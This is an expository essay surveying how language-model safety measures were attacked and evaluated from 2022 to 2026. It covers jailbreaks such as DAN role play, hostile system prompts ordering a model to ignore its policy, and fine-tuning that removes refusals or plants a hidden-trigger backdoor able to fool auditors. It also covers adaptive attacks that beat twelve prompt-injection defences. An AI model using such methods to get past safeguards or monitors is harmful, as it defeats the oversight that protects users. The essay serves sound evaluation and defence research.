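Ziegler had already called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), posted under a username on 17 September 2022, was more critical. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Random sampling still found failures, and the attack training had not reduced their rate. The post said that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression.

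Severe failures also remained. After the paper came out, co-author Nate Thomas spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced an excerpt in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

A follow-up analysis suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. It rated more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as more likely harmless than not, although most of them contained injuries. It could catch such examples only because the threshold was very strict. The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the contractors' style. If so, the doubled search time would apply mainly to people who attacked in the same way.

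dmz proposed three main changes. The first was to reward contractors for finding severe failures. Redwood had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which naturally led them to the border of the definition. A classifier trained on hints of injury had little reason to improve on exploding eyes.

The second was to retrain much more often. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep using a trick that worked. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, described finding successful attacks and then trying variations on them. The company expected its old strategies to fail once Redwood updated the model. More frequent updates would have made contractors look for new weaknesses sooner.

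The third was to change the task. The classifier could let an injury through because it had not understood the story. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a crate will crush a character's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out. The next sentence implies the injury by stating only that the timer ran out. A larger model might not miss the implication. The team was more worried about harms that require skill, such as an AI system breaking into the computers that monitor it. They thought a better task would count only vividly described injuries and involve training the generator itself to avoid them.

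Ziegler had made a related criticism of the definition to Filan. Redwood had used the same broad definition of injury for training and testing, so the classifier had no margin for error. Ziegler wished the team had tested against a narrow definition, limited to clear injuries, and trained against a wider one. The classifier could then have made mistakes on ambiguous sentences and still blocked every clear injury.

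### Would a better model have solved it?

Readers of the reassessment argued about how much the model's limited ability had contributed to the failure. Quintin Pope gave the exploding-eyes excerpt to GPT-3, which also missed the injury when asked directly but became much more reliable when the prompt told it to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because the excerpt came from an attack on Redwood's classifier, and that the relevant test would be to attack the new model with the same tools and see how long it took to make it fail. Pope agreed that this would be interesting but said the tools might be hard to adapt to a model that reasons in words before it answers.

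Thomas's objection matches what researchers had learned from image defences, where old attacks were a poor test of new systems. Pope's result still suggests that more capable models could have avoided this particular mistake, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better. Their classifier had only 304 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's total. But they thought they would be in much the same position with larger models, because even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand.

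The project does not show whether attack training could have produced a reliable chat assistant. It tested one small classifier on one kind of story, and its designers thought they had run the training process badly. For that reason, dmz said it was not a convincing negative result. Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, thought the reassessment might be too harsh, since not finishing a task doesn't necessarily mean failing at it.

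Redwood did not repeat the experiment with the proposed changes, which would have meant almost starting again. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved to simpler tasks whose failures a program could check, such as deciding whether the brackets in a string are properly paired. This allowed much faster experiments, but the new tasks no longer required human judgement, which had made the original task resemble testing an assistant for harmful answers.

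## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 after release, 2022 to 2024

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, anyone with a web browser could try to get past an assistant's refusals. Until then, such attempts had mostly come from people the laboratories employed or paid. Unlike InstructGPT, ChatGPT refused many harmful requests. In 2023 OpenAI and Meta published figures showing that GPT-4 and Llama 2 behaved more safely on average than earlier models, but outside researchers found that an attacker could undo much of the improvement. Both companies have since replaced these models several times, so the results do not describe current assistants.

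### Public attacks on ChatGPT

Four days after ChatGPT's release, the programmer Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, wrote about getting ideas for crimes out of the chatbot. He argued that if nobody can build a safe chatbot, the public needs to know that to discuss the consequences. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates from the week after the release. The database filed it under the heading "Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease".

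In the best-known early jailbreak, users asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, who had no rules. According to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, users got slurs and conspiracy theories this way, although OpenAI's content policy prohibited hateful and deceptive output. Ganguli and colleagues had already found the same weakness to role play in Anthropic's assistant.

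Within days, some users found that the original DAN prompt no longer worked, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. People kept adapting the idea. They were more fully adaptive attackers than Anthropic's crowdworkers, because they could return to the same model as often as they liked and build on one another's successes.

Users' posts showed that ChatGPT had weaknesses, but not how often it failed, because people share the attempts that work and nobody counted the ones that did not. Many of the published answers were also offensive rather than dangerous.

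### GPT-4's safety figures

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a safety document called a system card, compared the model with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of half-sentences that OpenAI had also used to test InstructGPT, GPT-4 wrote toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

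The figures for disallowed and sensitive requests come from prompts that OpenAI assembled internally to elicit hate speech, advice on self-harm or crime, and similar content. Classifiers and people judged the answers. OpenAI called the prompts challenging, but it had built these tests to compare versions of the model quickly during training, and such comparisons need the same prompts for each version.

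OpenAI also chose content areas that it was already working to improve. This made the test useful for checking whether that work had succeeded, but less likely to expose problems nobody had thought of. If the company took its final figures from the same prompts it had used to compare versions during training, those figures would also somewhat overstate the model's performance, as with any test set that developers reuse.

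The 82% is a relative reduction, so GPT-4's actual rate depends on GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 had answered 10% of the disallowed requests, GPT-4 would have answered 1.8%. People who asked once and gave up would get 82% fewer harmful answers. Someone who kept trying would need 39 attempts instead of 7 for a better-than-even chance of success, if each attempt were independent. An attacker who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer.

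### Fifty experts without a success rate

OpenAI had also asked more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4, beginning in August 2022. They specialised in subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry, biological risks and disinformation, so they could judge some answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers could not. They could also change their approach after seeing the model's replies. OpenAI used their findings to improve the model. For example, after an early version gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical, OpenAI collected more training data on requests of that kind.

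The published results of this work are descriptions and examples, which OpenAI said it had picked to illustrate particular risks. They don't include a success rate or an estimate of how long an expert needed to get a harmful answer. The experts also worked on early versions and on versions with unfinished safety measures. OpenAI's own staff attacked the release version on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch. The figures in the report therefore came from fixed prompts rather than from people who could adapt their attacks.

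OpenAI wrote that jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4, printed an example, and said that developers would need extremely reliable safety measures as models became more capable. It had paid labelers to try to get around the refusals and had trained GPT-4 on the results, which helped but did not solve the problem. The company also relied on monitoring and on suspending users who repeatedly broke its rules, neither of which the 82% figure covered.

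### Llama 2's 2,000 prompts

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for people to download and run on their own computers. For the main safety test in *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations designed to provoke unsafe answers. It sorted its adversarial prompts by topic, such as crime or unqualified medical advice, and by style of attack, such as role play or misspelling. These prompts were more hostile than ordinary customer requests, but every model in the comparison received the same ones.

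Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and Meta counted an answer as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model produced violations on 4.45% of the prompts, about 88 of them. The percentage combines severe and mild violations. Meta found relatively more violations among requests for professional advice, partly because the model sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional".

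Falcon, another openly available model, had a slightly lower violation rate of 3.88%. The difference is about 11 prompts and could easily be chance. Meta's researchers noticed that Falcon tended to give answers of only one or two sentences, which contained less unsafe material but were less helpful. Falcon did much worse on the average ratings they published alongside the violation rates.

An automated test called ToxiGen, which measures hateful language about different groups, gave a far better result. The 34-billion-parameter chat model wrote toxic text in 0.02% of cases. For the 70-billion-parameter model, safety training cut the rate from 24.60% to 0.01%. The improvement was real, but scores were now too close to zero to be useful for comparing good models. Meta's raters had found dozens of violations in the same 34-billion-parameter model.

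Meta also had its models red teamed by more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as election fraud, and published a measure of the effort a successful attack took. Early in the process, each person found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that made the 7-billion-parameter model break the rules. After several rounds of attacks and retraining, the rate fell to 0.45, so the average time per successful prompt rose from 33 minutes to more than two hours.

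This rate is closer to a security measurement than any percentage in the GPT-4 report. It resembles the search times that Redwood Research measured for its injury filter, and it improved more than they did. Still, 350 people working at the later rate would find about 158 successful prompts in an hour. Like Redwood's figures, the average counts failures of any severity.

Meta measured what share of the previous round's successful attacks each new version of Llama 2 resisted, and the average was 90%. This is weaker evidence of how well the model would resist new attacks, because Meta used data from the attack rounds in training. Meta wrote that good quantitative scores were not enough, since even very rare failures can cause noticeable problems.

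### The same toxicity test with hostile instructions

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 2,400 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. Of these, 1,200 were non-toxic and 1,200 were toxic ones that the benchmark's makers had flagged as especially challenging. As in the original benchmark, the researchers sampled 25 continuations of each and counted how often at least one was toxic.

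They ran the test with two system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The ordinary prompt described the model as a helpful assistant. The hostile prompt also told it to ignore OpenAI's policy and encouraged toxic language, and the researchers repeated these instructions in the user's message. The table shows the share of half-sentences that led to at least one toxic continuation, with the largest GPT-3 model for comparison.

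| Model | System prompt | Toxic half-sentences | Non-toxic half-sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% | 100% |

With the ordinary prompt, both newer models were much less toxic than GPT-3, which supports OpenAI's claim of improvement. GPT-4's result of 31% is far above the 0.73% in OpenAI's report, but the two figures are compatible because Wang and colleagues used harder half-sentences and gave the model 25 chances to fail on each.

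With the hostile prompt, the safety training made almost no difference. GPT-4 also scored higher for toxicity than GPT-3.5, with an average maximum of 0.94 on the toxic half-sentences against 0.86. Wang and colleagues suggested this was because GPT-4 followed the misleading instructions more precisely. In 2022, InstructGPT had similarly been more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be offensive.

The result applies to an attacker who can write the system prompt. A business building a product on GPT-4 could do that, but an ordinary visitor to the ChatGPT website could not. The researchers did not give GPT-3 the hostile instructions, so the table does not show whether GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3 under the same attack. The attack was weak by security standards because it used the same instructions for all 2,400 half-sentences.

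Toxic language is a fairly mild harm when the user has asked for it, but researchers found similar weaknesses in how models refused dangerous requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reported attacks that succeeded on every request in a set drawn from the developers' own red teaming, including all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that existing automated attacks on text were too weak to distinguish a robust model from a fragile one, so a failed attack did not prove that a model was safe. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that automated attacks developed on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates from 2.1% for Claude to as much as 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

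Wei and his co-authors thought one cause was that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gives a model its abilities. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) provides newer evidence for this explanation, from attacks that fail against a model separately but succeed when combined.

### Removing refusals by further training

These attackers could change only the text a model received. Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 could also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its servers. The GPT-4 system card had not covered custom fine-tuning, but it had warned that the original model's harmful abilities remained latent.

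In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured the effect with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers reported the share that received the worst grade.

| Model | New training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Harmful | 1.8% | 91.8% |
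| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Harmful | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Ordinary instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |

GPT-3.5 has two different starting rates because the researchers used different system prompts. An even smaller fine-tune on harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate to 88.8%. As far as the researchers could tell, none of their attacks triggered OpenAI's checks on training data. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing.

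The last two rows involve no attacker. A business that fine-tuned a model on harmless examples, perhaps to make a tutor for schoolchildren, could have weakened its refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues found that mixing examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data partly restored the model's refusals. For GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on harmful examples, this cut the rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

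A refusal rate measures how a model behaves now, but not how little training it would take to change that behaviour. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both had excellent rates before the experiment. Testing the altered model again would catch the failures in the table, but the researchers also made a version of GPT-3.5 that behaved badly only when a request included a hidden trigger. It gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of the 330 plain requests, eight more requests than the original model, and to 63.3% when the trigger was added. An auditor who did not know the trigger could have run all the plain requests and concluded that little had changed.

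### Safety in the first few words

So little training was enough largely because of the way an answer begins, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its choice of each token depends on the ones before it. The researchers found that safety training had mainly changed how the model chose the first few tokens. If the answer opened with a refusal, the rest was usually harmless. If it opened differently, the model continued much as it would have without safety training.

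Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer made up of the tokens $h_1,\dots,h_n$. The probability that the model writes this answer is

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_2,\dots,h_n\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose an untrained model has a 60% chance of starting to comply and, once it has started, a 90% chance of finishing. It then gives a harmful answer 54% of the time. Training that cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% lowers that rate to 0.09%, even if the chance of finishing stays at 90%.

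A test that sends ordinary harmful requests and counts refusals measures only the probability that a model starts to comply multiplied by the probability that it then finishes. Two models might each start to comply 0.1% of the time, with one usually finishing and the other finishing only 1% of the time because it had learned to stop. On 330 requests, the expected number of harmful answers is about 0.3 for the first and 0.003 for the second, so both would most likely get a perfect score. An attacker who can influence the opening of the response would succeed much more often against the first. A longer list of ordinary requests would measure the product more precisely but would not show which probability training had changed.

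The clearest evidence came from models without safety training. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The rate for Google's Gemma fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model with no safety training could therefore look nearly as safe as a trained one, as long as its answers started with a refusal. Qi and colleagues wrote that models with such shallow safety training "can appear safe in pre-deployment testing".

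When the safety-trained Llama 2 was given the start of an answer that complied with a harmful request, it went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases after five tokens and in 57.0% after 40. Harmful fine-tuning most changed which tokens the model produced at the start of an answer, which helps explain why the fine-tuning worked so quickly.

Qi and colleagues thought ordinary training methods encouraged this shortcut. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a crime and then refuse partway through. RLHF scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, almost none of those answers start harmfully, so it is rarely penalised for how it would continue after a harmful start. Training that raises the average score of the model's usual answers therefore does little to change how it continues after an unusual opening.

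To test the idea, the researchers trained Llama 2 further on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. When they again started its answers with 40 tokens of compliance, it continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0% before the extra training. The success rate of an automated attack on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the model became only slightly less useful. These results support the explanation, but the automated attack still targeted only the opening words, so an attacker who adapted to the new training might have done better. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and the experiments covered two small open models, not GPT-4.

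Later researchers have extended safety further into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes interrupting a harmful answer partway through by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that point clearly indicates that the text is harmful, and the signal gets stronger as the answer goes on. Across three models, the training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method. It was still 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, so the improvement did not depend only on the opening.

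### The case for the companies

OpenAI and Meta were right that average behaviour had improved, and the improvement mattered because most users do not attack a chatbot. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 10,000 contain a plainly worded harmful request and 1,000 contain a skilled attack. Cutting compliance with the plain requests from 10% to 1.8% would prevent 820 harmful answers, even if every attack still succeeded. That is a large benefit if the harmful answers are insults or bad advice, but it would be less reassuring if the 1,000 attackers wanted something much more dangerous.

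Some jailbreakers had harmless aims. Fortune (2023) described one who used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Ernest Hemingway. A researcher told the magazine that such people belonged to a tradition of breaking new technology that went back at least to the telephone hackers of the 1950s.

OpenAI also argued that it could learn from releasing its models. It used data from earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to jailbreak, and ChatGPT's users had tried far more attacks than 50 experts could. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, and the June version also resisted a public jailbreak better. GPT-3.5 became less cautious over the same months, with its share of questions answered rising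 from 2% to 8%.

Meta's red teaming also seems to have had lasting benefits. *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of automated attacks and defences, found that the Llama 2 chat models were still the most robust to many of the attacks it tested, including some developed after the models' release. But Meta could not fix copies that people had already downloaded. Learning about a model's flaws by releasing it works better when the company can update the model everyone uses and the harm done before the update is tolerable.

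Developers have since made their standard tests harder but still report percentages. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability, including sophisticated jailbreaks and harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reported major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. Google tested the model without external filters, which is sensible because people can download the model and run it without them. But like OpenAI's 82% figure, an improvement over an older model doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to succeed.

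## Twelve language-model defences retested in 2025

As attacks on language models spread, companies and academics built defences against them, and many reported that attacks almost never got through. In October 2025 Nasr and thirteen other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other organisations published a retest of twelve such defences. They got past all twelve, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

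Two of the defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The others dealt largely with prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in material that an assistant reads while working for a user. For example, an assistant that looks up a calendar entry might find instructions in it to email a stranger.

### The original tests

Three of the defences change the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has tuned to block known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that scan for suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON use hidden checks. Data Sentinel has the model repeat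 a secret word while reading the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign that the model is following instructions in that text.

The designers had mostly tested these defences with fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs that they ran briefly and did not adapt. MetaSecAlign's designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles email, calendars and similar office tasks. The designers had trained most of the filters on known attacks, so testing them on more known attacks was much like an ordinary held-out test. Data Sentinel's designers also tried some adaptive attacks, but they too reported almost no misses.

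### Access and budget

Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of access. The strongest could inspect everything inside the model, the second saw the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs, and the weakest saw only the finished text. The researchers assumed that all three had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence worked, not how hard it was to break.

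On AgentDojo, an automated search made at most 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. When the target was a filter, the search program also received the filter's confidence score. In other tests, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model and gave it the published description of the defence.

### Results of the retest

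The attack on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, compared with the 2% its designers had reported. Success rates were 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, success rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attack to more than 95% with the search.

The 1% figure came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the same fixed attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 5% of the time. Results for two general-purpose models show more clearly what each defence added.

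| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
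| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who used only that attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no protection, although the search beat the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. On Gemini, the fixed attack showed that several defences did little, but it was most misleading about PIGuard and MELON, which stopped it completely.

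Nasr and colleagues concluded that the prompt-based defences made models no more robust. This fits the Gemini results but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believed a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this. PIGuard also provided some protection, but it prevented Gemini from completing nearly half the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do.

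Knowledge of the defence raised the search's success rate against MELON on a Llama model from 76% to 95%. Against the other defences, the search may have succeeded more often than the fixed attack because it could adapt, because it had up to 800 attempts, or both.

### A competition with 500 people

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an AgentDojo assistant would come across during its work, trying to make it do something its user had not asked for. They could watch the assistant's actions and try again. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants whether a defence was in place.

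Participants beat every challenge. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. These figures compare one run of the search with the combined efforts of up to several hundred people. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

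In a challenge using Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON looks excellent by this average, and the large reduction would matter if attackers had to give up after a few tries. But many of the submissions came from inexperienced people, whose failures lower the average.

### Had testing become worse?

Nasr and colleagues wrote, with some justification, that adaptive testing of language-model defences was "strictly *worse*" than testing in the image field a decade earlier. Even a standard attack on an image classifier computed new pictures for the network under test, whereas a list of old jailbreak prompts is not adapted to the model at all. Attack programs for images were also reliable and needed little computation, while those for language models are slow and often do worse than skilled people.

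Taken literally, the claim is too strong. As late as 2017, almost no papers on image defences included an adaptive attack, so language-model researchers could hardly have done fewer, and Data Sentinel's designers had at least attempted one. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences to cover different techniques and did not count how many papers across the field used adaptive attacks. The comparison works better with 2020, when nearly all image-defence papers included one. Researchers who moved on to language models often did not apply the lessons of that earlier work.

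### Static and adaptive tests in 2026

Later studies mostly confirm that static tests make defences look too strong, but the gap between static and adaptive results varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the same twelve defences on two small open models. For each defence, it recorded the success rates of the most successful static and adaptive attacks. On one model these rates averaged 21.7% and 41.8%, and across both models the mean gap was 15.8 percentage points.

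That is far less than the jump from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign. It may even overstate the difference, because He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. They also built a new defence that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. They tested it better than most of the twelve defences were originally tested, but they ran the attacks themselves.

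In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another over up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could remember earlier rounds, while the defending model started afresh each time. In the first round alone, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising at the end.

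Repetition alone could produce such an increase, since a 1% chance of success per try becomes 14% over 15 independent tries. So the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. Every attacker had 15 attempts, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers who could see this history won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. The attackers evidently gained from learning as well as persistence, at least in these scenarios. The first-round rates were low partly because the researchers had revised their scenarios to let successes emerge over several rounds.

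In another experiment, Jain and colleagues sent the messages from 62 successful contests again, unchanged. The messages worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against the other two. This helps explain why old attack lists are weak tests, since a new model can resist most of the attacks collected on an older one without being any harder to attack with new ones.

The average success rates also hid large differences between scenarios. In one that tested whether a model would reveal a password, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. In another, where attackers invoked a false authority to get a paper accepted, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can pick a task on which that model is weak.

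Adaptive programs sometimes miss the best attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, achieved substantial success against most defences that had stopped a static attack. In a few cases, mainly with weak defences, its attacks did worse than the static one. Testers should therefore keep the old attacks and count whichever attack works best on each case, as Carlini and colleagues had recommended for images.

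Some researchers now attack their own defences and limit their claims accordingly. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on its new detector succeeded for 98% of harmful requests on one model and 94% on another, without the detector flagging any of them. The paper claims only that the detector catches unsafe requests from people who are not adapting to it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) retested a detector with a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings, and their attacks got past it 46% of the time on average. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time against their redesigned detector. Static tests are still common, according to *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents.

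### Why these tests are hard to do well

Adaptive testing has problems of its own. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that research on attacks had moved from well-defined problems to vague ones. People disagree about which outputs are harmful, and even a plainly harmful output may not mean the attack achieved anything. If a user pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing.

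The attacker in these tests also has few limits, and in some tests may retrain the model. Retraining would have been pointless in attacks on image classifiers, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate. Companies add to the difficulty by changing their models without notice, so when an attack stops working, outside researchers often cannot tell whether the model has improved or the company has put a filter in front of it.

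Rando and colleagues also reported opposing views, including that jailbreaks might be a simpler problem than adversarial images, because a developer only has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier has to give the right label in every context. But even the restricted image problem remains unsolved after more than a decade of work.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, first posted in 2025, measured some of the noise in these tests. Common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, so two defences that differ by ten points may be equally good. The same attack on the same Llama model succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on technical choices such as how the researchers formatted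 the conversation and how precisely the computer stored the model's numbers. Researchers also often compare attacks that had different budgets.

Noise of this size can easily reverse a ranking of similar defences, but it cannot explain a rise from 2% to 96%. Beyer and colleagues accept that small datasets are enough when an effect is large, and cite a convincing demonstration that used 50 prompts. The problems they describe therefore weaken claims of modest improvement more than they weaken the main result of the 2025 retest.

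Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, proposed simplifying some of the tests. Researchers could check whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which a program can detect, or reveal a key that its developers trained it to keep secret. Nobody would then have to judge whether an answer was harmful, and different teams could compare their results. As they acknowledge, progress on such a task may not carry over to real products. People studying the real problem have found simple rewordings that beat most leading models and that automated tests had missed.

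They also predicted that outsiders, who had retested image defences, would rarely do the same for language-model defences because the work costs too much. The retest of twelve defences appeared later that year, but several of its authors worked at the companies best able to pay for such research.

### Unreliable judges

Most jailbreak tests use a language model as a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that the measured success rate of particular attacks differed by up to 25% depending on the judge. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, the filter removes the answers the judge would have flagged, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score while letting through harmful answers that the judge also misses.

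*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from four models under attack. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, many judges did little better than chance. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The human labellers saw only answers that an initial automated judge had called harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. The judges would look better on a sample of all answers, but an attack's reported success depends on how they label these doubtful cases.

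The paper corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{corrected}}=\text{ASR}_{\text{reported}}\times\text{precision}$$

If a judge reports that an attack succeeded on 80% of requests but only half of its "harmful" verdicts are right, the corrected success rate is 40%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. It worked by trying many variations, each of which the judge could wrongly label harmful. Unreliable judges can therefore make a model look more vulnerable in worst-case tests than it is, or less vulnerable when they miss a real failure.

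This criticism applies less to the retest by Nasr and colleagues. They checked their successful attacks by hand, after noticing that automated attackers sometimes learned to score highly without achieving the goal. In AgentDojo, a program can also check whether the assistant sent a forbidden email. Success is much easier to define for prompt injections of this kind than for harmful advice.

Refusals can also distort a comparison. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to one adaptive attack came from its declining to engage. A different attack, which used persuasion, showed that the model had become less robust on the prompts it did answer.

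### Should the attacker have an unlimited budget?

Nasr and colleagues justified assuming that attackers have ample computing power by pointing to cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors does not provide comparable security.

Schwinn and colleagues disagreed, arguing that an attacker with no limits can usually get past any defence, so testing with one is more useful for checking that an attack works than as a realistic threat model. If every defence eventually fails, calling them all "broken" also doesn't help a company choose between them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, similarly describes current protection as "bounded rather than absolute" and notes that results depend on the attack budget.

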